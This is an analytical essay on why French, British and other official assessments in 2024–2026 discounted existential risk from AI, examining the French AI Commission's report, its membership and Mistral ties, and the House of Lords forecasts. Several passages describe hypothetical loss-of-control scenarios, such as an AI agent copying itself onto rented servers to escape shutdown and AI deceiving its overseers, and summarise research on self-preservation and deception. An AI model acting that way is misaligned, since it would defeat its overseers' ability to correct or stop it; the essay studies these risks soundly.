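# Government assessments that discounted existential risk from AI

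## What counts as discounting existential risk, and three explanations for it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads publicly warned of this risk, and governments met to discuss the dangers of the most capable systems. Between 2024 and 2026, however, several official bodies dismissed the risk, set it aside for later or stopped mentioning it. They included a commission advising the French government, parliamentary bodies in London and Paris, the hosts of the Paris AI summit, and the US federal government.

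A government assessment that discounts existential risk from AI is some reason to worry less if capable people with access to experts looked hard and found little. It is a much weaker reason if they were protecting a national industry or repeating what companies had told them. Telling these explanations apart first requires being clear about what counts as discounting, because a government body can set a risk aside without having judged it small.

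### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Existential risk has a fairly settled definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It is a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The clearest example would be an AI system that engineers a disease and kills everyone. A world in which AI systems make every important decision, and people can never regain control, could also qualify, even if nobody died. Extinction must be premature to count because humanity will end eventually, in the heat death of the universe if not before, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

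Catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk because it covers very large harms, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity recovers. An earlier paper by Bostrom, *Existential Risks*, distinguished "endurable" disasters, which a population can recover from or learn to live with, from "terminal" ones, which annihilate or permanently cripple it. If a terrorist group used a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen that killed ten million people before a vaccine arrived, the attack would be catastrophic but not existential.

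Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The term does not specify how much harm results. For example, a company's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might copy itself onto rented servers in several countries, so that its engineers cannot find and shut down every copy. The result might be a few weeks of cleanup or much greater harm.

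Definitions of "loss of control" differ in scope. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned, uses the term where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording for emergency planning, but cautions that even a permanent loss will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as those where AI systems actively undermine it.

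The most useful classification comes from the research group Apollo Research. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues rated twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop. They call a minor and easily contained event a "deviation". A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still end it with difficulty. Only a "strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as human extinction. They excluded permanent disempowerment as too uncertain, so the scheme does not cover everything in Bostrom's definition. They also worry that, without an agreed meaning, people will raise exaggerated alarms over small incidents and feed the view that loss of control is a "remote, impalpable, and speculative threat", which may be how some official scepticism began.

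### What governments had accepted by mid-2024

Two public texts from the spring of 2023 set the terms of the debate. They are easy to confuse, and France's AI Commission did so in its March 2024 report. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and raised questions about propaganda and lost jobs, but it did not use the word "extinction". More than 31,000 people have signed it.

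The word "extinction" does appear in the statement that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, announced on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In a single sentence, its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause, law or timetable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center noted that Meta's leaders had not. The difference between this statement and the call for a six-month pause matters when an official body sets out to answer "the alarmists", because a good case against the pause does not refute the claim about extinction.

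Neither text committed any government to anything. Washington's first big official step came on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden singled out AI models that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception. He told the Commerce Secretary to make developers of such models report on their training runs, their protection of the finished models from theft, and their safety tests, including tests for self-replication. Until officials wrote a better rule, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

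Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park in England, and the UK government published it. The declaration describes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models, and lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible causes. It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The governments also promised a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. The declaration lists France and the United States among the countries "represented", and the Reuters report *Britain publishes "Bletchley Declaration" on AI safety* (James and Suleiman, 2023) described the text as agreed with countries including the United States and China.

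The next summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, two months after the French commission had reported. Sixteen companies, including Meta and the French start-up Mistral AI, agreed there to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable". In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, and governments had a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". The leaders of France, the United States and nine others agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Twenty-seven nations promised to develop shared thresholds for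 severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

By the middle of 2024, governments had agreed in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm and might be hard to control, but they had not agreed at Bletchley that it could cause extinction. An official body that called extinction far-fetched was contradicting the scientists' statement of May 2023, but not necessarily anything its own government had agreed to. A French or American official who stopped speaking of catastrophe or control was departing from a text that France and the United States had accepted.

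### Four forms of discounting

The most direct way to discount the risk is to claim that AI systems cannot or will not kill or permanently disempower humanity. A milder way is to call the risk remote, which can mean improbable or far off, and official texts do not always make clear which. Someone who says the danger is at least twenty years away has not said how likely it is after that.

Denying the risk and calling it remote are both findings about how likely or how near a harm is, and facts can confirm or refute them.

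Ranking the risk below other concerns is harder to interpret. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, welcomed the shift in attention to "the most pressing concerns", including disinformation, data security and bias. He wanted effort to go first to the risks "most likely to create problems". His ranking includes a claim about likelihood, but many rankings don't. A committee may put bias first because it falls within the committee's remit or because the committee knows what to do about it.

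A low probability does not by itself justify a low priority. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which is worse than many harms that are certain to happen. Readers therefore cannot infer a body's estimate of the risk from its list of priorities.

A government that postpones dealing with the risk ranks it below other priorities, but we can infer just as little from this about how likely the government thinks the risk is. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Someone who thinks the danger is quite serious could still choose to wait if every available rule looked useless.

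Governments also sometimes remove words about the risk, as when a ministry renames an institute or a summit's hosts leave out a sentence that the previous hosts had included. Because this asserts nothing, later events cannot show that they were mistaken. Officials may have dropped the words because they think the risk is tiny, because they associate the words with political opponents, or because a foreign partner objected. The Bletchley text never contained "extinction", so the words governments could remove were mostly "catastrophic", "control" and "safety".

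### What each explanation predicts

If evidence drives a body's scepticism, the body should engage with the strongest opposing work, not just newspaper accounts of it. It should also give its reasons, say what period they cover, and change its view when the facts change. This last test is hard to apply to a commission that reports once and disbands, so one has to look instead at whether the government that took its advice changes its view.

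*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is a good recent example of evidence-driven caution, though it does not come from an official body. It reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three co-authors independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on the last of these. The paper's overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible". The two available studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, and the evidence on situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) leaned slightly against it.

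Uuk and colleagues are careful about what these findings mean, though someone looking for reassurance could quote them. They grade the quality of the evidence and give no probability. Their verdict is based on systems available up to mid-2025 and does not refute the theoretical arguments for loss of control. They also say that their choice of studies was probably biased towards striking positive results. Three of the six authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, and a campaigner would be unlikely to invent such a modest verdict. An official body could reach a sceptical conclusion by the same standard, and that conclusion would deserve to be taken seriously.

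Industrial policy is state action to build up a national industry, in this case AI companies, computing capacity and the use of AI across the economy. If industrial policy drives the scepticism, a country's official view should depend on its place in the AI race and come with requests for investment. A country trying to catch up has reason to play down risks that might justify rules for its young companies, while a leading country has reason to play down anything that might slow it.

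An explanation that gives both the leader and the follower a motive risks fitting every case, even concern about safety. In the same UK government press release, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called Britain a world leader in AI safety and tied AI's "true potential" to controlling the risks. A request for money is therefore weak evidence for the explanation. Much stronger evidence would be a change of official view that followed a change in a country's industrial hopes, with no new facts about AI in between.

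Lobbying should leave more specific evidence. The official text would repeat positions that companies had already pressed, ideally in similar words. Records would show access, such as meetings or seats on the body, or financial stakes, such as shares held by its members. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and Meta's leaders did not, so the industry had no single position for a sceptical text to follow, and a claim of lobbying has to identify which companies influenced it. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because people who read the same research often come to the same view without any lobbying.

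These explanations can all be true of one document. A ministry that wants a national AI champion will ask the founders of the most likely candidates for advice, and the founders will make the arguments that suit them. Officials may accept some of those arguments because they are right. The explanations are easiest to tell apart when one influence changes and the others don't. For example, if experiments begin to show AI systems evading their overseers while the national industry's position stays the same, officials have a reason to change their assessment if they follow the evidence, but not if they follow the industry.

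A motive does not refute an argument. If a commission argues that language models cannot plan, tests of the models will settle whether it is right, even if its members own shares in AI companies. Motive matters when a body gives a verdict without reasons or summarises evidence that nobody else can inspect, because readers then have only its honesty and care to rely on. The same rule applies to people who warn of existential risk, including the company heads who signed the statement of May 2023 and went on building the systems it was about.

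## France's AI Commission, March 2024

In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, then France's prime minister, created an Artificial Intelligence Commission to advise her government. This was four months after the extinction statement and six weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The co-chairs were Anne Bouverot, chair of the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris, and Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France who studies innovation. They delivered their report to President Macron on 13 March 2024. Their mission was to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to data.

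The French Artificial Intelligence Commission published its report in English as *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024). Most of its 126 pages concern growth, jobs, training, public services, data and computing power. The commission dealt with existential risk mainly in two short sections, five pages in all, of a first part called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". It concluded in one that we should not be afraid of AI, though we must be vigilant, and in the other that we should prepare for an AI that is smarter than us. Because the commission expected machines to surpass people in many areas, it needed a reason to think people would be safe when that happened.

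### The argument that AI will not end humanity

The commission began with the claim that today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity, which it contrasted in its summary with "the horror scenarios put forward by some". The claim was correct in March 2024, but most of the people who had given the warnings accepted it too. They were afraid of later systems, which the commission's claim did not cover. The pause letter, for example, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

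The commission used history to explain why people feared AI anyway. People once feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, and by 1900 they feared being electrocuted in the street. The commission called some of these fears imaginary and others "very real", noting that railways caused serious accidents to which the authorities had to respond. It concluded that the response to AI should be proportionate and should not deprive the public of the technology's benefits.

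The history does suggest that public alarm is poor evidence of danger. The commission cited a poll in which 68 per cent of French, 79 per cent of Chinese and 74 per cent of American respondents supported a pause in AI development. It was reasonable not to treat those numbers as a measurement of risk. But the signatories of the extinction statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much to invent the technology. This weakens the parallel with the 1830s, when the warnings that railways would cause blindness did not come from leading railway engineers.

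The lesson from history also depends on which technologies one picks. Trains and electricity kill people in separate accidents, and engineers learn from each one. The extinction statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, where a single event can do so much damage that learning by trial and error is ruinous. Taking nuclear weapons as the precedent would lead to a very different lesson. No list of precedents could include a technology that had ended humanity, because people can only make such a list if humanity has survived.

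The commission's chapter on growth gave a reason to doubt the comparison with earlier inventions. It argued that AI could automate the production of ideas as well as of goods and services, and so might raise the growth rate permanently. Aghion went further when he and Bouverot appeared before French parliamentarians on 26 March 2024. According to OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the French parliamentary science office's record of the hearing, he said that AI is an extraordinary tool for research because it can improve itself and handle complex problems. He may only have meant that machine-learning systems get better with more data. Still, self-improvement is the property that most worries people who think humans could lose control quickly. If AI differs from earlier inventions in the ways that matter for growth, its dangers may well differ too.

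The commission also argued that there will be many tools containing AI rather than "one AI". It pointed out that a healthcare tool needs different precautions from an online advertising tool. The tools do differ in how people use them, but the commission had explained in its introduction that developers first train a large general model and then adapt it to many tasks. If a hospital's assistant and an advertiser's assistant run on the same model, they share its defects, including any tendency to deceive. Regulators who sort risks only by use will miss such defects.

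The commission came closest to arguing directly against existential risk in a single sentence, where it wrote that no AI can yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" pose an existential threat to humanity. "Let alone" implies that an AI would have to surpass people at everything before it could threaten humanity, which is doubtful. A system that was far better than any person at breaking into computers or designing pathogens could be extremely dangerous even if it was very bad at plumbing. The commission had good reason to expect such uneven progress. It quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is easiest for people is often hardest for robots, and it cited the repeated delays to self-driving cars. If progress is uneven, machines might overtake us at the dangerous tasks long before they match us at every task.

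The commission relied on AI becoming smarter than people gradually, and said this superiority would "in all likelihood" not be sudden. Its only argument for this was that it expected AI assistants to become progressively more competent. It expected models to learn to reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world over the coming "months, years and decades". By about 2030, it thought assistants would probably support people continuously and in every task, including thinking and making decisions, though it called the timeframe uncertain.

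Gradual progress would help, because people would see trouble in weak systems before they built strong ones, and could fix it. But this works only if somebody is looking for the trouble and if progress is slow compared with how fast governments act. AI's abilities could improve smoothly and still go from harmless to dangerous in the five years between French presidential elections.

A gradual change could also be dangerous. The Singapore Consensus counts passively ceding control to machines as a loss of control, and this could easily happen in a society whose members consult an assistant about every decision. The commission included constant support from assistants in its good outcome. In its bad outcome, manipulated information weakens democracy, workers feel out of place among ever more competent machines, and a few companies take most of the wealth. The bad outcome did not include AI escaping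 human control.

The commission concluded that existential threats cannot be "the alpha and omega of our approach" to policy because they are "still hypothetical and may never materialize". Hardly anyone had proposed making them the only concern, and neither of the 2023 warnings contained such a proposal. Deciding how much attention extinction deserves alongside other concerns requires at least a rough estimate of its probability, which the commission did not give.

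The commission was much bolder about hypothetical benefits. It estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to France's GDP by 2034, assuming that AI would raise productivity about as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, or as digital technology did in the United States around 2000. It also graphed a further, permanent growth effect, while admitting that the size of this effect was impossible to quantify. Rough estimates are fine when nothing better is available, and the commission acknowledged that it could not predict the future. But if two historical episodes are enough to project a benefit ten years ahead, being "still hypothetical" is a weak reason to set a harm aside.

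The commission denied existential risk only for AI systems that existed at the time. It called the danger from later systems hypothetical and ranked it low.

### The mix-up over the 2023 warnings

The two sections have five footnotes between them. Two cite opinion polls, one cites the research organisation RAND's study of biological attacks, and one cites a paper on how to define levels of AGI. The fifth should cite the extinction statement, but the commission got the citation wrong.

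According to the main text, 60 experts and celebrities signed a declaration in spring 2023 that ranked extinction by "out-of-control AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Apart from the number of signatories, the description matches the Center for AI Safety's statement. But the footnote gives the title, publisher and date of the pause letter, which does not mention extinction.

The commission's count of signatories is far too low for both texts. Hundreds of people had signed the extinction statement when the Center announced it, and the pause letter has many more signatures. The commission also added the words about out-of-control AI. The statement's wording is "extinction from AI", which also covers a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen.

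A wrong footnote does not refute an argument, and mistakes like this slip into long reports written in six months. But the drafters were most likely working from memory or press coverage, since anyone who had the extinction statement open would have noticed that the footnote led somewhere else.

None of the five footnotes cites a work arguing that advanced AI could escape human control, although researchers had published such arguments for years. Some of the experts and stakeholders at the commission's 600 hearings may have made this case, but the commission did not quote or answer them in the two relevant sections. If its scepticism came from the evidence, the commission should have engaged with the strongest opposing work on this subject, but it did not.

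The Commission could have examined the arguments about extinction as carefully as it examined an AI model's exam results. It reported that the model had done better than 90 per cent of human candidates on certain American bar exams, but warned that the questions might have been in the training data. It added that passing the exam is a sign of wider legal competence in a person but may not be in a language model.

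### What the commission meant by vigilance

The commission called existential threats hypothetical but immediately added that they "call for vigilance". It therefore thought France must be able to evaluate the most advanced AI systems and anticipate new risks. It also accepted that AI could pose risks "even for humanity as a whole".

The commission's chart of generative AI risks lists "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident" among the systemic ones. Researchers usually call a model's behaviour emergent when nobody designed it, so the first phrase comes close to what people who fear a loss of control have in mind. The commission did not explain either term. Its discussion of systemic risks covered lost jobs, the concentration of power and, briefly, the existential threat, which it considered hypothetical.

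The most ambitious proposal was a World AI Organization established by treaty. Governments and intergovernmental organisations would hold half of the seats. Representatives of research, private bodies that serve the public interest, companies, and local or regional territories would share the other half. The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, and would regularly assess the state of knowledge about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A separate and largely autonomous body could take charge of the standards. The commission wanted France to lay the foundations at the AI summit it was due to host in late 2024 or early 2025.

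This proposal went well beyond what the governments had agreed at Bletchley Park. A body with binding powers over AI developers would help guard against loss of control if it chose to work on the problem, and a commission that considered AI harmless would be unlikely to suggest one. But the proposal was also partly a French bid to host the organisation, with France as "a point of equilibrium" between the United States and China. The commission also wrote that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the 2023 summit, though the Bletchley declaration does not contain the word "existential", and that France had instead promoted a vision that acknowledged risks but also emphasised benefits.

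The commission proposed spending little on evaluating and governing AI. It estimated that its 25 recommendations would cost €27 billion over five years. Recommendation 24, for a public and private system to evaluate AI, would receive €15 million, or about 0.06 per cent of the total. Training the creative professions in AI would receive €20 million. The proposals on French, European and global governance together made up about one per cent of the total.

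These sums don't show how likely the commission thought the danger was, because evaluating models costs much less than building chip factories, and money from companies would presumably have come on top. The work the commission wanted evaluators to do is more telling. In the section on fear, their purpose was to anticipate new dangers from the most advanced systems. The detailed plan mostly concerned whether products are reliable, free of bias and in conformity with the EU's AI Act, which was then close to adoption. The commission noted that without good standards many markets could stay closed to AI. It called adversarial testing, in which independent teams try to make a system misbehave, a very promising method. But it did not ask evaluators to find out whether an AI could deceive its overseers or copy itself, possibilities that Biden's executive order had raised five months earlier.

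The commission also opposed putting a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", in charge of applying the AI Act in France. It wanted the existing regulators of medicine, finance and other sectors to develop their own expertise. That is a sensible way to deal with an AI system that misreads X-rays, but it is less suited to a danger that comes from the general model itself, because the medical and financial regulators could each assume that the other was looking into it.

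The French government later created a specialised body anyway, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, which the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle presented in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). This need not be a reversal, because an institute can test models without regulating anyone. The ministers presented it as a way to create trust, the same reason the commission had given for much of its own evaluation plan.

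### The parliamentary hearing of 26 March 2024

Two weeks after delivering the report, Bouverot and Aghion discussed it in public with members of the parliamentary science office (OPECST) and the Senate's delegation for foresight. According to the OPECST record, nobody asked them about extinction or loss of control. Bouverot said that AI carries risks, particularly "societal and environmental" ones, and Aghion spoke of the fear that AI would destroy jobs and concentrate wealth and power.

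The politicians asked about deepfakes, fraud, the French language, rural communes, medical deserts and semiconductors. One senator wondered whether AI might develop at the expense of human intelligence. In his opening remarks, Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chaired the science office, had asked for less science fiction and more action. The fantasies he named, mass unemployment and miraculous growth, were both economic.

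Bouverot said that people had recognized certain risks of social networks only late, and that France should avoid repeating this with AI by studying the risks now. This is a good argument for examining dangers while they are still hypothetical, and it applies to existential risk perhaps more directly than she intended. Disinformation and biased software had already done harm by March 2024. The argument applies best to dangers that have not yet appeared, and the commission had given those the least attention.

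She also volunteered that the commission regretted not having dealt better with AI's effect on the environment, which she called a major subject. She expressed no such regret about loss of control. This difference shouldn't be given much weight, because several senators and members of parliament had an interest in the environment and nobody in the room was pressing her about extinction. The hearing suggests that the commission's priorities matched those of the parliamentarians it addressed. Hardly any French politicians raised existential risk, so a commission could give it four sentences without anyone thinking it biased or careless.

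The co-chairs were much more insistent about money. Aghion said that countries that had stayed out of past technological revolutions had declined economically and been dominated by others. He asked the political parties to treat AI as a cause for national unity, as they do defence, and to keep to the plan whichever of them was in power.

### Who sat on the commission

The commission had fifteen members, including the co-chairs, assisted by fifteen rapporteurs. The report gives their names but not their employers. Several members worked for companies with a great deal at stake. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joëlle Barral was a research director at Google DeepMind. Arthur Mensch was the chief executive of Mistral AI, the Paris start-up he co-founded in 2023. Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, then became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder.

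Two more members, Bernard Charlès of Dassault Systèmes and Luc Julia of Renault, came from large French companies that use or sell advanced software. The others were Gilles Babinet, who co-chaired a national advisory council on digital affairs; the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun; the computer scientists Nozha Boujemaa, Isabelle Ryl and Gaël Varoquaux; the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier; and Martin Tisné, who works in philanthropy. None of the fifteen was known mainly for research on controlling very advanced AI.

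Pause IA, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, criticized Cédric O's position on the commission in a counter-report by its volunteers. The group had its own reasons for finding fault with the commission, but the position was a problem even if no one broke a rule, because a shareholder in a company that develops AI was helping to decide how dangerous the government should think AI is and how much public money should go into the industry.

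The commission defended its independence in a short note on method. Members were appointed for their expertise and served in a personal capacity. They met weekly, and the commission said "open, adversarial discussions" had made its work more objective. It said it had reached its conclusions independently of the executive and the legislature, but did not mention independence from companies. The recommendations represented a "majority consensus", and the note does not record who disagreed or about what.

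When the parliamentarians asked about the AI Act, Bouverot gave another reason for listening to companies. She said that applying the law well requires a technical understanding of AI, and therefore discussions with researchers and company representatives. She added that regulators also need good, independent public research to support them. She mentioned a new institute on AI and society, which the École normale supérieure and Université Paris Dauphine had founded, and stressed that it was entirely independent of the big technology companies.

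Her point about expertise is a strong and fair defence of having people from industry on the commission. In 2023 the people who best understood the largest models mostly worked for the companies that built them. Without any of them, the commission might have made more serious mistakes than a bad footnote. The four members with ties to Meta, Google DeepMind or Mistral were also too few to outvote the other eleven.

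Deference may have mattered more than votes, though. On a technical question such as whether AI could escape human control, an economist, a lawyer or a trade unionist will tend to defer to the most famous AI scientist at the table. That was LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI threatens humanity. He seems to have been sincere, and other scientists without a stake in any company agreed with him. A commission that wanted an adversarial discussion of existential risk could have invited Hinton or Bengio to join as well, or at least printed their side of the argument.

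The commission wanted to keep its proposed World AI Organization, which would set standards, separate from the fund that would finance AI projects, to "prevent potential conflicts of interest". The commission's own members, however, had both judged the dangers of AI and decided how much to spend on it.

### What the commission asked for, and who would gain

The commission's main request was for €5 billion of public investment a year for five years. Aghion told the hearing that France had so far committed about €3 billion over eight years, so the request would raise annual investment roughly thirteenfold. He thought this realistic because it was only 0.3 per cent of public spending, and he expected the resulting growth to help repay the public debt.

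The commission also wanted a €10 billion "France & AI" fund to build up AI companies and help other companies adopt AI. Aghion said €3 billion would be public money and €7 billion private, mostly from large companies, because France lacks the pension funds that invest in start-ups in the United States.

The commission allotted 45 per cent of its €27 billion budget to technological and industrial investment, with more than half of that for a European chip industry. Another 35 per cent would go to public services such as health and education, and 10 per cent to spreading AI through the economy, with a preference for European products. Companies that rent computing power to develop AI would also get a tax credit if the computers were in France.

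Mistral is the clearest beneficiary. The French company trained large models, needed a great deal of computing power and sold a European alternative to American products. The commission's support for an open ecosystem of AI developers also suited Mistral and Meta, which published models that anyone could download and adapt.

But some of the recommendations would have hurt the members' employers. The commission wanted tougher competition policy against the dominant technology companies, and it named Google among the three that control most of the cloud market. It suggested that heavy investors in computing power commit one per cent of it to developing countries, and Google and Meta would have had to give the most. It also wanted developers to be open about their training data. These proposals make it hard to believe that the companies dictated the report.

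French industrial policy explains more of it. The commission mainly feared national decline. In its summary, it warned that France must rise to the challenge of AI "or risk losing control of our future". It meant dependence on the United States and China, not the loss of control to machines that AI safety researchers warn about. It also wrote that a country that wants to control its future cannot just use AI systems "developed elsewhere". The remedy for that kind of dependence is to build more AI faster.

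The commission also worried about public opinion. It wrote that unless AI gave more power to citizens and workers, the country risked a "mass rejection of AI", and it wanted awareness campaigns and public debates in "AI cafés". Because it was trying to persuade a nervous public to adopt AI, it had an obvious reason not to dwell on extinction. This does not prove that it understated the risk, since Britain's government had wanted AI investment just as much and had still held a summit on the dangers. But the French commission had been told to find a way for France to lead in AI, so a warning about existential risk would have been a little surprising.

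### Mistral and the AI Act

The clearest sign of company influence on French policy came during the AI Act negotiations in autumn 2023, while the commission was at work. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for the large general models on which other products depend. Mistral argued publicly that the law should regulate the uses of AI instead, and Cédric O campaigned against strict rules on models. In November, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models and proposing codes of conduct for developers instead. The version that negotiators agreed on in December still put duties on developers of general models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

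The commission argued that there will be many tools, each with its own precautions, rather than "one AI". Mistral had been saying something similar. If regulators accept this argument, they will scrutinize hospitals and advertisers more and the company that trained the model less. Two of the commission's members had ties to Mistral, so it is natural to suspect that the argument came from them.

The resemblance is weaker evidence of Mistral's influence than it looks. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, published in 2021, already sorted AI systems by what people use them for, two years before Mistral existed. A French official could have taken the argument directly from that proposal. Showing that Mistral had put it into the report would require drafts, minutes or the recollections of someone who was there.

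A complaint about disclosure is better founded. In its chapter on international governance, the commission described France's position in the AI Act negotiations as an attempt to reconcile "protection and innovation". It did not mention there that Mistral had pressed for much the same position, or that Mistral's chief executive was a member of the commission.

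## Two parliamentary inquiries of 2024: the House of Lords and the French science office

France's AI Commission assessed the dangers of AI in the same report that asked for billions of euros to develop it. Two parliamentary bodies with no investment programme to promote also studied AI in 2024: a committee of the House of Lords, the UK's unelected upper chamber, and OPECST, the French parliament's science office. They are a useful comparison, though an imperfect one, because their members are politicians who want their country to do well out of AI.

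### What the Lords set out to study

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* came out on 2 February 2024, six weeks before the French commission reported. The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written submissions and published the evidence online. None of its thirteen members declared a stake in a company that builds large AI models. Lord Kamall had an unpaid seat on the advisory board of the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology firms and gave evidence to the inquiry. This is a much weaker tie than the French commission's members had to Mistral or Meta.

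The committee limited itself to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to the next three years. The chair, Baroness Stowell, said at the first hearing that the committee wanted to look at "the here and now", according to UK Parliament's transcript. These limits were a sensible way to keep the inquiry manageable, but they also meant that the committee had not set out to study the long-term risk it later called exaggerated.

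### The Lords' forecasts

For most harms the committee used a scale from the government's National Risk Register, on which a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths or damage in the tens of billions of pounds. This threshold is so low that an attack that killed 1,100 people would be in the same class as one that killed ten million. The committee expected the most immediate security harms, such as fraud, cyberattacks and terrorist propaganda, to be "minor to moderate", which on this scale means no more than 200 deaths.

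The House of Lords report called catastrophes "not likely within three years" but did not rule them out, and it described three ways they might happen. A model might help someone release a biological or chemical agent. More advanced models might become destructive cyber tools that improve themselves and, to some degree, replicate. Or a model connected to the water, gas or electricity supply might suddenly fail.

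The committee put existential risk in a category of its own. In its main scenario, governments and companies build extremely intelligent AI into important systems to gain an advantage. People then lose control, either by handing it over gradually or because the AI pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. For scale, the committee cited estimates of two to five billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than seven billion from an engineered extinction. Its category is therefore wider than Bostrom's, since humanity might eventually recover from losing two billion people.

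The committee found it "almost certain" that no existential risk would materialise within three years (by early 2027) and "highly likely" that none would within a decade. It described the overall likelihood as "non-zero" and a "remote chance".

British intelligence analysts attach numbers to phrases like these. On their published scale, "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent, and a "remote chance" is at most about 5 per cent. The committee gave no percentages with its forecasts, and it can't have been following that scale strictly. If it is 80 to 90 per cent likely that AI causes no existential catastrophe within ten years, the chance that it does cause one is 10 to 20 per cent, which is above the scale's limit for a remote chance. The committee presumably meant something much lower, but readers cannot tell whether it meant 5 per cent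 or one in a million, and these would justify very different policies.

### How well the evidence supported them

The three-year forecast had good support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the extinction statement, told the committee that existing systems could not construct and carry out long-term plans, which he thought they would need to do to overcome human resistance. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute also considered current capabilities "meaningfully different" from those that an existential threat would require. Russell is one of the best-known people warning about AI, so his agreement with the sceptics about present systems made it reasonable to be confident about the near future.

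"Almost certain" may still have been a little strong. Elsewhere in its report, the committee saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in capability, and thought developers might begin to use AI to build AI. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told it there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk, which the committee called an "intelligence blind spot". It did not explain how it could be so sure of the next three years without such indicators.

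The forecast for the decade had much less support. The committee cited surveys in which respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, while noting that others thought this unlikely. If only AI of at least human level could cause an existential catastrophe, the chance of one by 2035 would be below 10 per cent. The French commission had made a similar assumption, which is doubtful here too because AI progresses unevenly. Russell "could not say with any certainty" that researchers would need more than 20 years to overcome the shortcomings he had listed. His answer is consistent with the committee's forecast but does not support it.

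In its executive summary, the committee went further and declared that wider concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated". Its seven paragraphs on the subject did not use that word, and acknowledged that the possibility and timing remained a matter of debate and concern for some experts. The committee did not show that the concerns were exaggerated, because it neither said how large a risk the worried people claimed nor gave reasons for thinking the true risk was smaller. Most signatories of the extinction statement could have accepted both of the committee's time-bound forecasts.

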